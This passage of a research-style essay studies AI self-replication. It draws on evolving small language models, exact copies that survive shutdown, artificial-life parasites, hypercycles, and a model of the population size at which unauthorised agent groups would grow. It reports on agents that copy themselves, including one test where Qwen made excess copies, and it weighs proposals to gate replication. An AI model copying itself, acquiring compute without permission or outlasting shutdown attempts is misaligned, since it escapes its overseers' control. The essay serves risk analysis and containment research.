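Other lineages carried extra material, and in each case selection preserved what it tested while the rest decayed. One lineage carried a table that controlled a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. Selection on the score alone produced a perfect player in 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics card. During those steps, one mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and another damaged the mechanism that produced useful variation. A second lineage carried 100 facts that had no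 effect on its success. After 300 steps, it could answer 84 of the 100 questions.

These experiments use very small models in an environment built for them, and Hintze followed the long lineages one at a time. They show that a language model can evolve, but little about how often this would happen without someone arranging it.

### The cost of teaching a child

A large model contains far more information than it could write into a genome, so to reproduce this way it has to produce text for its child to learn from. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models available, which he first trained to write a suitable genome.

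The parent's makers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (pieces of text, typically a few characters long). Training a child on 2 billion tokens of its parent's output took two days on a rented data-centre processor and cost USD 100 to 200, or took three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. The child learned the genome well, and 13 of 16 further offspring worked, but it learned much less of everything else. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with its parent's 79, and recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on seven benchmarks.

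Hintze estimates that increasing a child's training to 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days and give it about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. Training a hundred such children would occupy one consumer graphics card for about four and a half years. On his best-fitting curve, benchmark performance levels off at about 41% of the parent's advantage, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so performance may not level off at all.

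The one grandchild Hintze trained did worse than the first generation and had no working offspring, but it was trained on only 100 million tokens. A child trained on the same amount had none either, so the cause is probably too little teaching rather than a fault in the genome. Still, nobody has yet shown a pre-trained language model reproducing by teaching over many successive generations, and each further generation would also be learning from a poorer teacher.

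An agent with access to its weight file would have no reason to accept these losses, since it could copy the whole file in minutes. The more resource-intensive method matters because it produces variation.

### Why exact copies survive but do not evolve

An exact copy is ideal for staying in operation. If an agent's host has a 10% chance of failing in any month, the agent lasts ten months on average. Suppose the agent keeps one copy with a second host that has the same chance of failing, independently of the first, and the survivor always replaces a lost copy before the next month. Both hosts then fail in 1% of months, so the pair lasts 100 months on average. The copies can be identical, and no unrelated AI system has to take part.

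Selection needs differences. If *z* is some trait of an agent, such as how cheaply it runs, and *w* is the number of copies it leaves, then selection changes the average of *z* from one generation to the next by

cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

The covariance measures whether agents with more of the trait also leave more copies. When all agents are identical, they have the same *z* and the covariance is zero. Some agents may still leave more copies than others because their hosts were more reliable, but the next generation will be exactly like the last. If a platform changes its rules in a way that stops one copy from working, none of the others differs in a way that might let it cope.

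Hintze tested whether a lineage could solve this by making slightly imperfect copies of its weights, using 400 populations, 100 at each of four mutation rates. Average scores on the block-catching game rose from 50% to only about 57 to 60%, because most changes that had any effect damaged the ability to copy. At the highest rate, 75 populations died out. Another twelve stopped mutating, each through a change that turned off the part of its own code that altered the weights. Models that copied themselves perfectly had no defective offspring, so they took over. When Hintze gave perfect copies no credit in a new test, all 80 populations died out.

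Evolution therefore tends to remove the variation it depends on. In living things, this process stops before copying becomes perfect, because accurate copying takes time and energy and because chance also affects which variants survive. Software can copy a file with no errors, so a lineage of models that controlled its own copying might evolve for a while and then stop.

This argument applies to the weights, but an agent also has memory and instructions, so exact file copying does not rule out evolution. The OpenLife agents rewrote the files that shaped their later sessions. If such an agent copied itself together with those files, its descendants would start out alike and then diverge, and they could pass on their changes. Selection could then favour one set of instructions over another while the weights stayed the same. Hintze's untested fifth mode, in which a model copies its weights and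 then trains the copy further, would make similar changes to the weights themselves. Both would allow a lineage to inherit what its members had learned, with much less effort than teaching a child from nothing.

### Evolvable AI and domestication

In 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an exchange about this possibility. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI", AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They proposed putting a control on a system's ability to copy itself. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that AI is domesticated rather than feral.

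Farmers decide which cows breed, so cows have become docile and productive instead of good at escaping. If people decide which AI systems to copy, selection should likewise favour systems that people find useful. People don't choose which feral animals breed, so the traits that spread are those that produce the most descendants, whether or not anyone benefits.

Boudry's description fits AI as it is now. Companies choose which models to train and keep running, and customers choose which to pay for. Even on Spore.fun, agents have offspring only when people buy their tokens. But domestication can end. Pigs that escape from a farm can breed in the woods, where nobody chooses which of them do. An AI system would do the equivalent if it obtained machines and kept making working copies of itself after people stopped helping. In the replication tests, AI systems have done parts of this, with the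 testers providing the rest.

Breeders also control only the traits they check. Hintze's block-catching lineage was domesticated in this sense, since he set the standard and the best player always became the next parent. The lineage became perfect at the game while its copying machinery got worse. Developers who select models by benchmark scores could miss similar declines in traits the benchmarks don't measure. Human selection is therefore a weaker reason to expect safe systems than useful ones.

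The proposal to gate replication targets the right step, because selection cannot accumulate anything without reproduction. It would also help against exact copies, which do not evolve but can outlast an attempt to shut down the original. However, it would be hard to enforce. A company can guard weights that stay on its own servers, but anyone can copy an open model, and Hintze's smallest replicators need only a single graphics card. Large models are easier to control for now because, as Hintze notes, they need so much computing power that secret copies would be easy to detect.

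If Boudry is right, a gate would do little harm, and it would help his view stay true, much as a fence keeps farm animals from becoming feral. The gate would have to let services start extra instances when demand rises, as they routinely do. In Zhang and colleagues' load-balancing test, a limit on the number of instances would have stopped Qwen's excess copies and still let Claude complete the task.

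## Finding what a replicating program takes from others

The replication tests followed an agent for one copy, or a small model for a few generations, but the needs of a lineage can change over a longer time. In artificial life experiments since the early 1990s, programs that could reproduce alone have had descendants that could not.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) introduced Tierra, a virtual computer for programs that copy themselves. The programs compete for processor time, which Ray compares to energy, and for memory, which he compares to living space. Only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read and run the code there. The code mutates through random changes. Ray kept the programs inside a virtual machine partly because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code could turn into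 viruses that nobody could eradicate.

Ray wrote a single ancestor program, 80 instructions long, that copies itself without using any other program. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves a free block of that length, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that the ancestor and its offspring fill the memory with about 375 programs. The system then starts deleting programs to make room, and it tends to delete those that are old or make many errors first.

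Parasites usually appear within a few million executed instructions. One arises when a change to a single bit turns the marker of the ancestor's copying code into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It copies only those 45, so its offspring lack the copying code.

A single mutation leaves such a program unable to reproduce by itself. But its search for the missing code extends a few hundred instructions into the surrounding memory. If an 80-instruction program lies within that range, the parasite runs this host's copying code to copy itself. The host loses nothing directly, although it now has a competitor that takes less time to copy. When hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copying code and die. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

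Some hosts then evolved resistance. When Ray placed a parasite between two programs of a resistant 79-instruction type, the parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite later overcame this resistance and coexisted with the 79-instruction hosts.

Other hosts, called hyperparasites, exploit parasites. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copying code, the code never returns control to the parasite. It also replaces the address and length that the parasite had stored with the hyperparasite's, so the parasite's processor spends the rest of its time copying the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites can reproduce alone but do better when there are parasites to exploit, so their dependence is facultative. It is also temporary, because they drive the parasites to extinction.

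That left a population of close relatives, in which a new kind of dependence evolved. A 61-instruction program begins its next round of copying by jumping to a marker at the end of a program, whereas its ancestors jumped to one at the beginning. The jump works only if a similar program sits just before it in memory, so a program alone in memory would leave no offspring. Execution enters the last part of the neighbour and runs on into the beginning of the program that jumped. Ray calls these programs social because each completes the jumps of the next.

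The social programs gained a genome 24% smaller than the ancestor's, partly because they used shorter markers. This was an advantage in the runs where Ray studied these interactions, because the system favoured small programs. But passing control from one to the next also made the social programs vulnerable to programs of only 27 instructions, which settled between them and captured control as it passed.

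Ray also divided the ancestor by hand into two programs, each with only part of the code for copying. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. Ray did not know whether such a partnership had ever evolved in Tierra.

### Why selection drops an ability

In 2012 Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed a general explanation for losses of this kind, the Black Queen hypothesis, named after the queen of spades, which players of Hearts try not to hold. Some functions take resources to perform and also benefit the neighbours. An individual that loses such a function saves those resources and keeps most of the benefit, as long as enough neighbours still perform it. Their main example is *Prochlorococcus*, a very common ocean bacterium. It lacks an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, and survives because other microbes remove the poison from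 the water.

A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that a function costs a program 2% of its offspring, and that a program without it leaves no offspring unless at least one of its eight neighbours has it. If a fraction *p* of the population has the function and neighbours are a random sample, a program without it has no helper with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. Both kinds of program do equally well when

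(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.02

which gives *p* ≈ 0.39. About 61% of the population would therefore end up unable to survive alone, for a saving of only 2%. With two neighbours instead of eight, the figure would be 14%. The function does not vanish altogether, because the rarer it becomes, the more often the programs without it die.

Tierra's parasite fits this pattern. A program that carries the code for copying has to copy that code too, which takes extra processor time, and its neighbours benefit because any program may run the code. If Ray had let programs run only their own code, the 45-instruction mutant would have died without offspring.

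### Coexisting without depending

Programs can also coexist for a long time without needing one another. Avida, a later platform, gives programs extra processor time for solving logic problems. Users can link each problem to a resource that programs deplete by solving it. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) compares a version in which four problems share one resource, supplied at 400 units per time step, with a version in which each problem has its own resource, supplied at 100.

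When each problem has its own supply of resources, programs that solve a problem few others solve have an advantage. If 90 programs solve one problem and 10 solve another, and 100 units arrive for each problem, the first group gets about 1.1 units per program and the second gets 10. The second group grows until programs in both groups get the same amount. If both groups draw on a single supply, the more efficient group can displace the other.

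In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues showed that competition for resources is enough to split one population into several distinct groups, even when conditions are the same everywhere. They found the most species at an intermediate supply of resources. A likely reason is that specialists gain too little when resources are very scarce, and that rare types have no advantage when resources are plentiful because nothing runs short.

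If one of these specialists disappeared, the others would still have their own resources, and more room, so coexistence is weak evidence of dependence. It would be stronger evidence if one group lived on what another produced. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* suggests a version of Avida in which solving a problem turns one resource into another instead of using it up. A program that specialised in the second resource would then fail without the programs that produce it, unless the resource also came from elsewhere.

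### Whether the first replicator needed company

Tierra and Avida start from a replicator that a person wrote, so they cannot show whether a replicator needs other programs in order to arise. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started from random programs. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and read them as programs in a language with ten instructions. In each round they joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves, with no reward for copying.

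Self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, and did so about as often without random mutation. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so replicators were rarely present at the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs interact and modify themselves.

An overlapping team has since revised that conclusion. The 2024 study detected replicators only once they dominated the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test for single programs, which runs a program beside random bytes five times in succession and checks how much of it survives. They could then compare interaction with blind search:

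| Source of new programs | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Running programs in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 among the favoured values | 94,000 |
| Mutating one byte in 200 at each step, all values equally likely | 950 million |
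| Mutating one byte in 200 at each step, with the favoured values | 1.9 million |

Interaction between programs does better than blind search at producing a replicator when all byte values are equally likely, but worse when the researchers choose more favorable odds. Those odds draw on some human knowledge, such as the fact that the number 64 helps a program start writing exactly one program length away. Still, the comparison shows that a replicator can arise without any contact between programs.

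It cannot spread that way, because a replicator in this system multiplies by overwriting its partner. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the partner as food. Whatever the partner contains, the replicator uses it only as 64 bytes of space. The first replicators therefore needed other programs as material, whereas Tierra's parasites needed a working ability their hosts had.

Contact with other programs does not guarantee a replicator either. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicator arose on its own in billions of executions. The shortest one the 2024 team could write by hand was 60 bytes long. When the researchers added one by hand, its copies often took over.

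The same team ran random programs for the Z80, a real processor, on a grid where only neighbouring programs could interact. Several kinds of replicator usually coexisted at first, forming what the team calls a sort of symbiotic ecosystem. Programs with a more robust way of copying then replaced them, so a mixed community can be temporary. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a close parallel with the earlier work of Nils Barricelli, in which replicating structures also emerged from interactions among simple elements.

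### The error threshold and the hypercycle

In one theoretical case, replicators need each other from the start. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that copying errors limit how much information a single replicator can keep.

Suppose that a genome has *L* letters and that each is copied wrongly with probability *u*. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ, which is close to exp(−*uL*). Suppose also that the best sequence leaves *σ* times as many copies as its mutants do. Selection can preserve it only if this advantage outweighs the losses to error, so that *σ* exp(−*uL*) is greater than 1. This means that

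*L* < ln(*σ*) / *u*

With an error rate of 1% and a tenfold advantage, the length limit is 2.3 / 0.01, or about 230 letters. Increasing the advantage to a hundredfold raises the limit only to about 460, while cutting the error rate to 0.1% at the original advantage raises it to about 2,300. Above the limit, mutants accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the population loses the sequence even though nothing outcompetes it. Ray saw a similar collapse in Tierra, where genomes "melt" and the community often dies out when mutations hit every program, or every second one, in each generation.

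Early life seems to have faced a circular problem. Accurate copying needs complex machinery, but a genome long enough to describe that machinery is probably too long for inaccurate copying to preserve. Splitting the information among several short replicators would not help if they only competed, because the fastest would eliminate the rest.

Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle as a way out in the late 1970s. Each replicator helps the next one to copy itself, and the last helps the first. If *x*ᵢ is the share of replicator *i* in the population and *k*ᵢ is the strength of the help it gets from the one before, then

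d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ*x*ᵢ₋₁ − *φ*)

where *φ* is the average growth rate of the whole population, subtracted so that the shares always add up to one. No member can take over, because its growth depends on a partner that would become rare. Four members of 230 letters each could together hold about 920 letters. With five or more members, the shares oscillate, and in a small population one of them could die out at a low point.

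The hypercycle's weakness is that selection does not reward a member for the help it gives, as the biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out in 1979. Suppose a parasite with share *y* gets help from replicator *i* − 1 with strength *k*ₚ and helps nobody. Its equation has the same form, and subtracting one growth rate from the other shows that the ratio *y*/*x*ᵢ grows at the rate

(*k*ₚ − *k*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ₋₁

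If *k*ₚ is even slightly larger than *k*ᵢ, the parasite displaces replicator *i*. The next member then loses its helper, and the cycle breaks. A parasite can easily have the larger value, since it carries nothing that helps others and can be shorter, like the 45-instruction program in Tierra.

These equations assume that all the molecules mix freely. In 1991 Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg simulated hypercycles on a surface, where molecules react only with their neighbours. The molecules formed rotating spirals that carried parasites outwards, and the hypercycle survived. The location of a population's members can therefore matter as much as their number.

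A replicator can also get past the error threshold without a group by copying itself more accurately, which lets it hold more information. Computers copy files almost without error, so the threshold is not a reason for an AI model to need partners. The threshold does apply to replicators that write out their own genome with occasional mistakes, such as Hintze's small language models.

### Larger populations as a source of variants

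A population can help its members even if they never cooperate. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated worlds whose populations reached more than 60,000 agents, each controlled by its own small neural network. The agents had no goal or reward. They had to find water, energy and biomass (the material of their bodies). An agent that had collected enough could produce a child with a mutated copy of its network.

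In one set of worlds, each with a beach beside water, agents wandered inland, failed to find their way back and died. Their biomass stayed on the land, so the population in the water slowly ran out of material. The population could recover only if some agents evolved a way to walk inland, eat and return.

The researchers ran each size of world four times, for up to two million steps. When agents had no sense of direction, all four populations that began with 2,048 agents died out, while all four that began with 32,768 were still alive at the end. When agents had a built-in compass, none of the populations that began with 2,048 died out, though one of those that began with 512 did. In further runs, with 32 or 64 repetitions, extinction was again rarer and came later in larger worlds.

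These agents did not need one another to eat or reproduce, and they competed for the same biomass. A larger population probably helped by producing more mutants, and so more chances for one to find its way back before it was too late. But the main comparison changed the area of the world along with the number of agents, and a larger world may also take longer to run down. The comparison therefore does not show how many agents would be safe in a world of fixed size.

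### From short programs to AI agents

In Tierra, the first program could copy itself without other programs, but some of its descendants evolved to depend on them. An AI agent that can copy itself alone could likewise have descendants that cannot, if they spent many generations among others that supplied what they needed. Testing only the original agent would miss this change, so researchers would have to periodically isolate members of the population and check whether each could still reproduce by itself.

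It is hard to say how likely this is for AI agents, because they are far more complex than an 80-instruction program and change in different ways. Ray designed Tierra's language so that many mutated programs would still work, whereas almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. AI agents change mainly through training and edits to their instructions and tools, and those changes are seldom random.

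Agents could become dependent faster than Tierra's programs did, because no mutation has to occur first. If a group shares a pool of tools, an agent can save money or memory by deleting its own copies, much as selection removed the parasite's copying code. Agents may also reverse the loss more easily, since a capable model can write a new script to replace a lost one, which no Tierra program could do. But it cannot write a replacement for a lost account or for weights that only another agent holds.

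## Estimating the smallest population that can last

A program that depends on its neighbours needs enough of them to survive. Tierra's parasites died out locally when hosts became scarce, and a group of AI agents that help one another may likewise be too small to replace the members it loses. Ecologists have studied this problem in animals since the 1930s.

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen put goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver. Fish in groups survived longer than fish on their own. The usual explanation is that slime from the fish binds the silver, so a group cleans the water faster than one fish.

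Ecologists now speak of an Allee effect whenever members of a population do better as their numbers rise. If the effect is weak, a small population still grows, but more slowly than a large one. If it is strong, a population shrinks when it is below a threshold size and grows when it is above it. The goldfish experiment showed that company helps survival, but it could not show such a threshold because it did not measure breeding.

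In *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026), Crawley and Tanaka built a mathematical model in which AI agents have a strong Allee effect. They were worried about agents that obtain computing power without permission and use it to start more agents. The equations would apply equally to agents that rent their servers honestly, as long as those agents have to work to add new members.

### Growth with and without collaboration

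An agent belongs to the population only if it is running and can help to add further agents. A copied weight file does not count until somebody or something runs it, and a main agent with its helpers counts as one. The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Number of agents in the population |
| *τ* | Average length of an attempt to add agents |
| *q* | Chance that one agent working alone succeeds in an attempt |
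| *p*(*N*) | Chance that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds |
| *κ* | Average number of agents that a success adds, per agent already there |
| *μ* | Fraction of agents lost during one attempt |

Suppose first that the agents work separately. During one attempt the population can expect to gain *κqN* agents and lose *μN*, so

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*κq* − *μ*)

The population grows if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ* and shrinks if it is smaller. For example, if a success adds half an agent per existing agent and 10% of agents disappear during each attempt, *q* has to exceed 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population, because doubling *N* doubles both the gains and the losses. If each agent succeeds 15% of the time, a population of ten thousand will decline, and so will a population of ten.

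Now suppose that all *N* agents work on one attempt and share what they find. The equation keeps its form, but the chance of success depends on *N*:

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*]

The required success rate is still *μ*/*κ*, which we call *r*. If *p*(*N*) rises with *N*, a small group may fall short of *r* while a large group of the same agents exceeds it. The critical population size is the *N* at which *p*(*N*) equals *r*.

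### The formula for the critical size

To calculate the critical size, one needs to know how fast *p*(*N*) rises. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, and make three assumptions:

1. Each further level of the tree multiplies the number of paths by *B*, so the work needed to search the tree grows exponentially with depth.
2. Each further level solves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise have failed, at a rate *ρ*.
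3. The useful work that the population does is proportional to *N*.

If *B* is 10, ten times as many agents can search one level deeper. If that level solves about 7.7% of the remaining failures, then every tenfold increase in numbers cuts the failure rate by 7.7%. In general, if a reference population of *N*₀ agents succeeds with probability *p*₀,

1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*), where *β* = *ρ*/ln *B*

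The exponent *β* is the collaboration gain. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *r* and solving for *N* gives

critical size = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *r*)]^(1/*β*)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the required success rate is 20%, and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical size of about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see the population shrink, even though a population of 500 would grow.

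Because *β* is small, 1/*β* is large, and modest changes in the inputs move the answer a long way:

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain doubled, to 0.07 | 86 |
| Collaboration gain halved, to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| Success rate of 16 agents raised from 0.10 to 0.15 | 90 |
| Required success rate raised from 0.20 to 0.25 | 2,930 |

In the last row, removing agents a quarter faster makes the critical size six times as large, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to contain such a population. The same sensitivity means a real threshold would be hard to estimate. Crawley and Tanaka fitted *β* to results that OpenAI had published for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a software-security benchmark, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the example's other numbers, those values give critical sizes from about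 90 to 1,800. Each fit used only three points, and the benchmark did not test whether agents can add members to a population, so Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that their curve is plausible.

### If losses rise or resources run out

The example assumes that agents disappear at the same rate at every population size. This could be true of agents whose credit runs out. It is less likely when somebody is looking for them, because a large group is easier to notice. If the required success rate starts at 0.20 for 16 agents and rises by 0.01 each time the population doubles, the critical size is about 30,000 instead of 463. If it rises by 0.02 per doubling, the extra losses grow faster than the benefits of collaboration, and populations of every size shrink.

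Losses could also fall as the population grows, as they did for the goldfish. Agents that warn one another of frauds, as OpenLife's did, might lose fewer members in a larger group. That would lower the threshold, and could create one even if group size had no effect on the success rate.

A more questionable assumption is that a success adds agents in proportion to the number already there. This fits a discovery that every member can use, such as a cheap host that accepts any number of customers, but not a success that yields a fixed amount of computing power. If each success added 50 agents regardless of how many had worked on it, and 10% disappeared during each attempt, the example's population would settle at about 73. Smaller groups would grow to that size and larger ones would shrink to it, so there would be no critical size.

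Even when everyone can use a discovery, the growth it brings eventually runs into limits. Suppose there is room for 20,000 agents, and each success adds proportionally fewer agents as the room fills up. The example's population then grows only when it has between about 570 and 4,800 agents. With room for 5,000, it never grows. Crawley and Tanaka say that their equations apply only while resources are plentiful, so the unlimited growth the equations predict above the threshold describes only the start of an expansion.

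### Whether ability grows with numbers

The threshold also depends on larger groups being better at the task. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) is the largest test of this so far. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. Each group's score was the share of tests its program passed. With no agent in charge, each one chose a piece of work, announced it to the others, did it, checked it and merged it into a shared code base.

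On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average score rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. The researchers went up to 1,024 agents on one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, where the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Larger groups were also faster. At the half-hour check, 128 agents had passed 30% of pandoc's tests, while one agent had not done so after two hours.

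If these scores were success rates, they would imply a collaboration gain of about 0.026 for the five programs together. For pandoc, the gain would be about 0.062 between 1 and 128 agents, and about 0.042 between 128 and 1,024. The example's value of 0.035 is therefore reasonable for this kind of work, although passing more tests is not the same as being more likely to succeed at a single attempt. The lower figure for the largest groups suggests that the gain may shrink as groups grow, in which case an estimate from small groups would put the threshold too low.

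Earlier studies with weaker models also found that gains levelled off. In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues had up to 40 instances of a model answer the same question separately and took the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Llama2-13B on school mathematics problems from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the much larger Llama2-70B scored with a single answer. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) connected more than a thousand GPT-3.5 agents in networks where they revised one another's work. The quality of the work rose slowly, then quickly, and in most networks stopped improving at around a hundred agents.

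#### The cost of coordination

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, got results much less favourable to teams. They compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, giving each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. The average difference in performance across all the teams and tasks was almost exactly zero. On financial analysis, where agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately, the best kind of team did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in Minecraft, the worst kind did 70% worse.

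The records of the planning task show why. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. The work of coordinating also grew faster than the team. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of reasoning turns rose roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. A single agent took about 7 turns, and their formula predicts 157 for ten agents. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once the team has more than three or four members.

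These results and Zhan and colleagues' are compatible, because the two studies held different things fixed. In *Agensh*, everyone had six hours and each new agent brought its own computing power. Each new agent also has its own budget in Crawley and Tanaka's model, so the *Agensh* results are more relevant to whether a threshold could exist. Kim and colleagues' results matter more for whether a population could afford to collaborate. If all the agents were equally busy, the 1,024 agents used about a thousand times as much computing power as one agent to pass 62% more tests. A population that pays its own costs would need a very valuable task to make that worthwhile.

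Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time, the result that held up best in their statistical checks. This does not count against the example, where the success rates are between 10% and 20%. The planning result does count against it if adding agents to a population mostly means doing steps in a fixed order, but nobody has published a measurement of whether it does.

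Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured how many tokens groups of 1 to 32 agents used to build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight and rose in larger groups. They did not measure success in that experiment, so eight may not be the most effective size.

#### Copies that think alike

Agents also add less than their number suggests if they all tend to have the same ideas. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics. If any two agents' answers have a correlation of *c*, then *N* agents provide as much independent evidence as

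*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

agents whose answers are unrelated. At a correlation of 0.1, 30 agents are worth 7.7 independent ones and 1,000 are worth 9.9. However large the group becomes, it is never worth more than 1/*c*.

In their experiments, 30 agents that debated hard multiple-choice questions were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents. On mathematics problems, 30 debating agents were equivalent to 1.8 independent agents, while 30 that each reconsidered their own answer were equivalent to about 6. Debate made the agents agree without making the group better informed. Changing how the agents communicated did not remove the limit, and only teams that mixed different models did better.

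If useful work followed the same formula, the population in Crawley and Tanaka's example could grow only if the correlation were below about 0.002. Copies of a single model are probably more correlated than that. But Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents were all answering the same question, whereas agents searching a tree can divide the branches between them. Zhan and colleagues' agents also shared one model, yet adding more of them still helped, probably because they claimed different pieces of work. A population of identical copies therefore needs a good way to divide its work, and a mix of models may do even better.

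#### When extra agents add nothing

In other experiments the benefits stopped or went into reverse:

- *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found no significant difference in quality between groups of 64 and 256 agents. In the largest group, about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing.
- *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance first rose and then fell as agents were added, while the cost in tokens grew with the square of their number.
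- In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks with 20 agents than with 10 but worked less efficiently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.
- In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent chose each action on the web by majority vote among several suggestions. On one benchmark, going from 1 suggestion to 20 cut its success rate from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because the vote split between different wordings of the same action.
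- *AgentsNet* (2025) gave networks of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents problems such as electing a leader. Success fell to nearly zero at 100 agents, but the problem itself gets harder as more agents have to agree, so this says little about a group that shares out a task of fixed size.

Crawley and Tanaka worked out what such limits would do to their example:

| How useful work changes with numbers | Sizes at which the population grows |
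|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to *N* | Above 463 |
| Rises as *N* to the power 0.72 | Above 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of about 1,500 agents | Above 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between 761 and 2,610 |

In the two cases where work stops rising, a collaboration gain slightly smaller than the example's 0.035 would leave no threshold, and the population would shrink at every size. This happens below 0.026 if work levels off and below 0.033 if it peaks and then falls. A group that becomes too large can let some members sit idle, as the agents in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* did, or split into independent teams. Levelling off is therefore more likely than a fall, at least for agents that can tell when they are hindering the group.

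Nobody has shown that any real AI population has a critical size of this kind. Crawley and Tanaka say their model does not establish whether current populations are near one. The published results on security tasks stop at 16 agents, although OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Because of this gap, they propose that developers increase population sizes gradually and measure what changes.

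### Extinction by chance

The equations so far describe averages. A small population can die out by bad luck even if its members gain more than they lose on average, whether or not they help one another.

Suppose that agents add others and disappear independently, and that losses run at 0.9 of additions. Of every 19 events, 10 are then additions and 9 are losses. Let *x* be the chance that the line descending from one agent eventually dies out. If the first event is a loss, the line has ended. If it is an addition, there are two agents, and both of their lines have to die out, which happens with probability *x*². Therefore

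*x* = 9/19 + (10/19)*x*²

The solutions are 1 and 0.9, and the smaller one applies to a population that grows on average. A single agent's line has a 90% chance of dying out. A population of *N* agents dies out only if all *N* lines do, so its probability of extinction is 0.9 to the power *N*. That is 35% for ten agents and 0.5% for fifty. Each extra agent reduces the risk by the same proportion, much as each extra dollar of reserves reduced an agent's risk of going broke.

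| Losses as a share of additions | Extinction from 1 agent | From 10 agents | From 50 agents | Agents needed for a 99% chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | Almost zero | 7 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 459 |

The table assumes that the rates never change and that each agent's luck is independent of the others'. The second assumption would be false for agents that all rent from the same host.

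Chance extinction is easy to mistake for a strong Allee effect, since in both cases most small groups die out and most large ones survive. But with an Allee effect, each agent adds fewer others or disappears sooner when the group is small, while with chance alone these rates are the same at every group size. In the case above, where only chance is at work, about one lone agent in ten would found a lasting population. An agent's dependence on a group is then facultative, because the others serve as spares. With a strong Allee effect, the dependence is obligate below the critical size, because a population that stays there shrinks on average.

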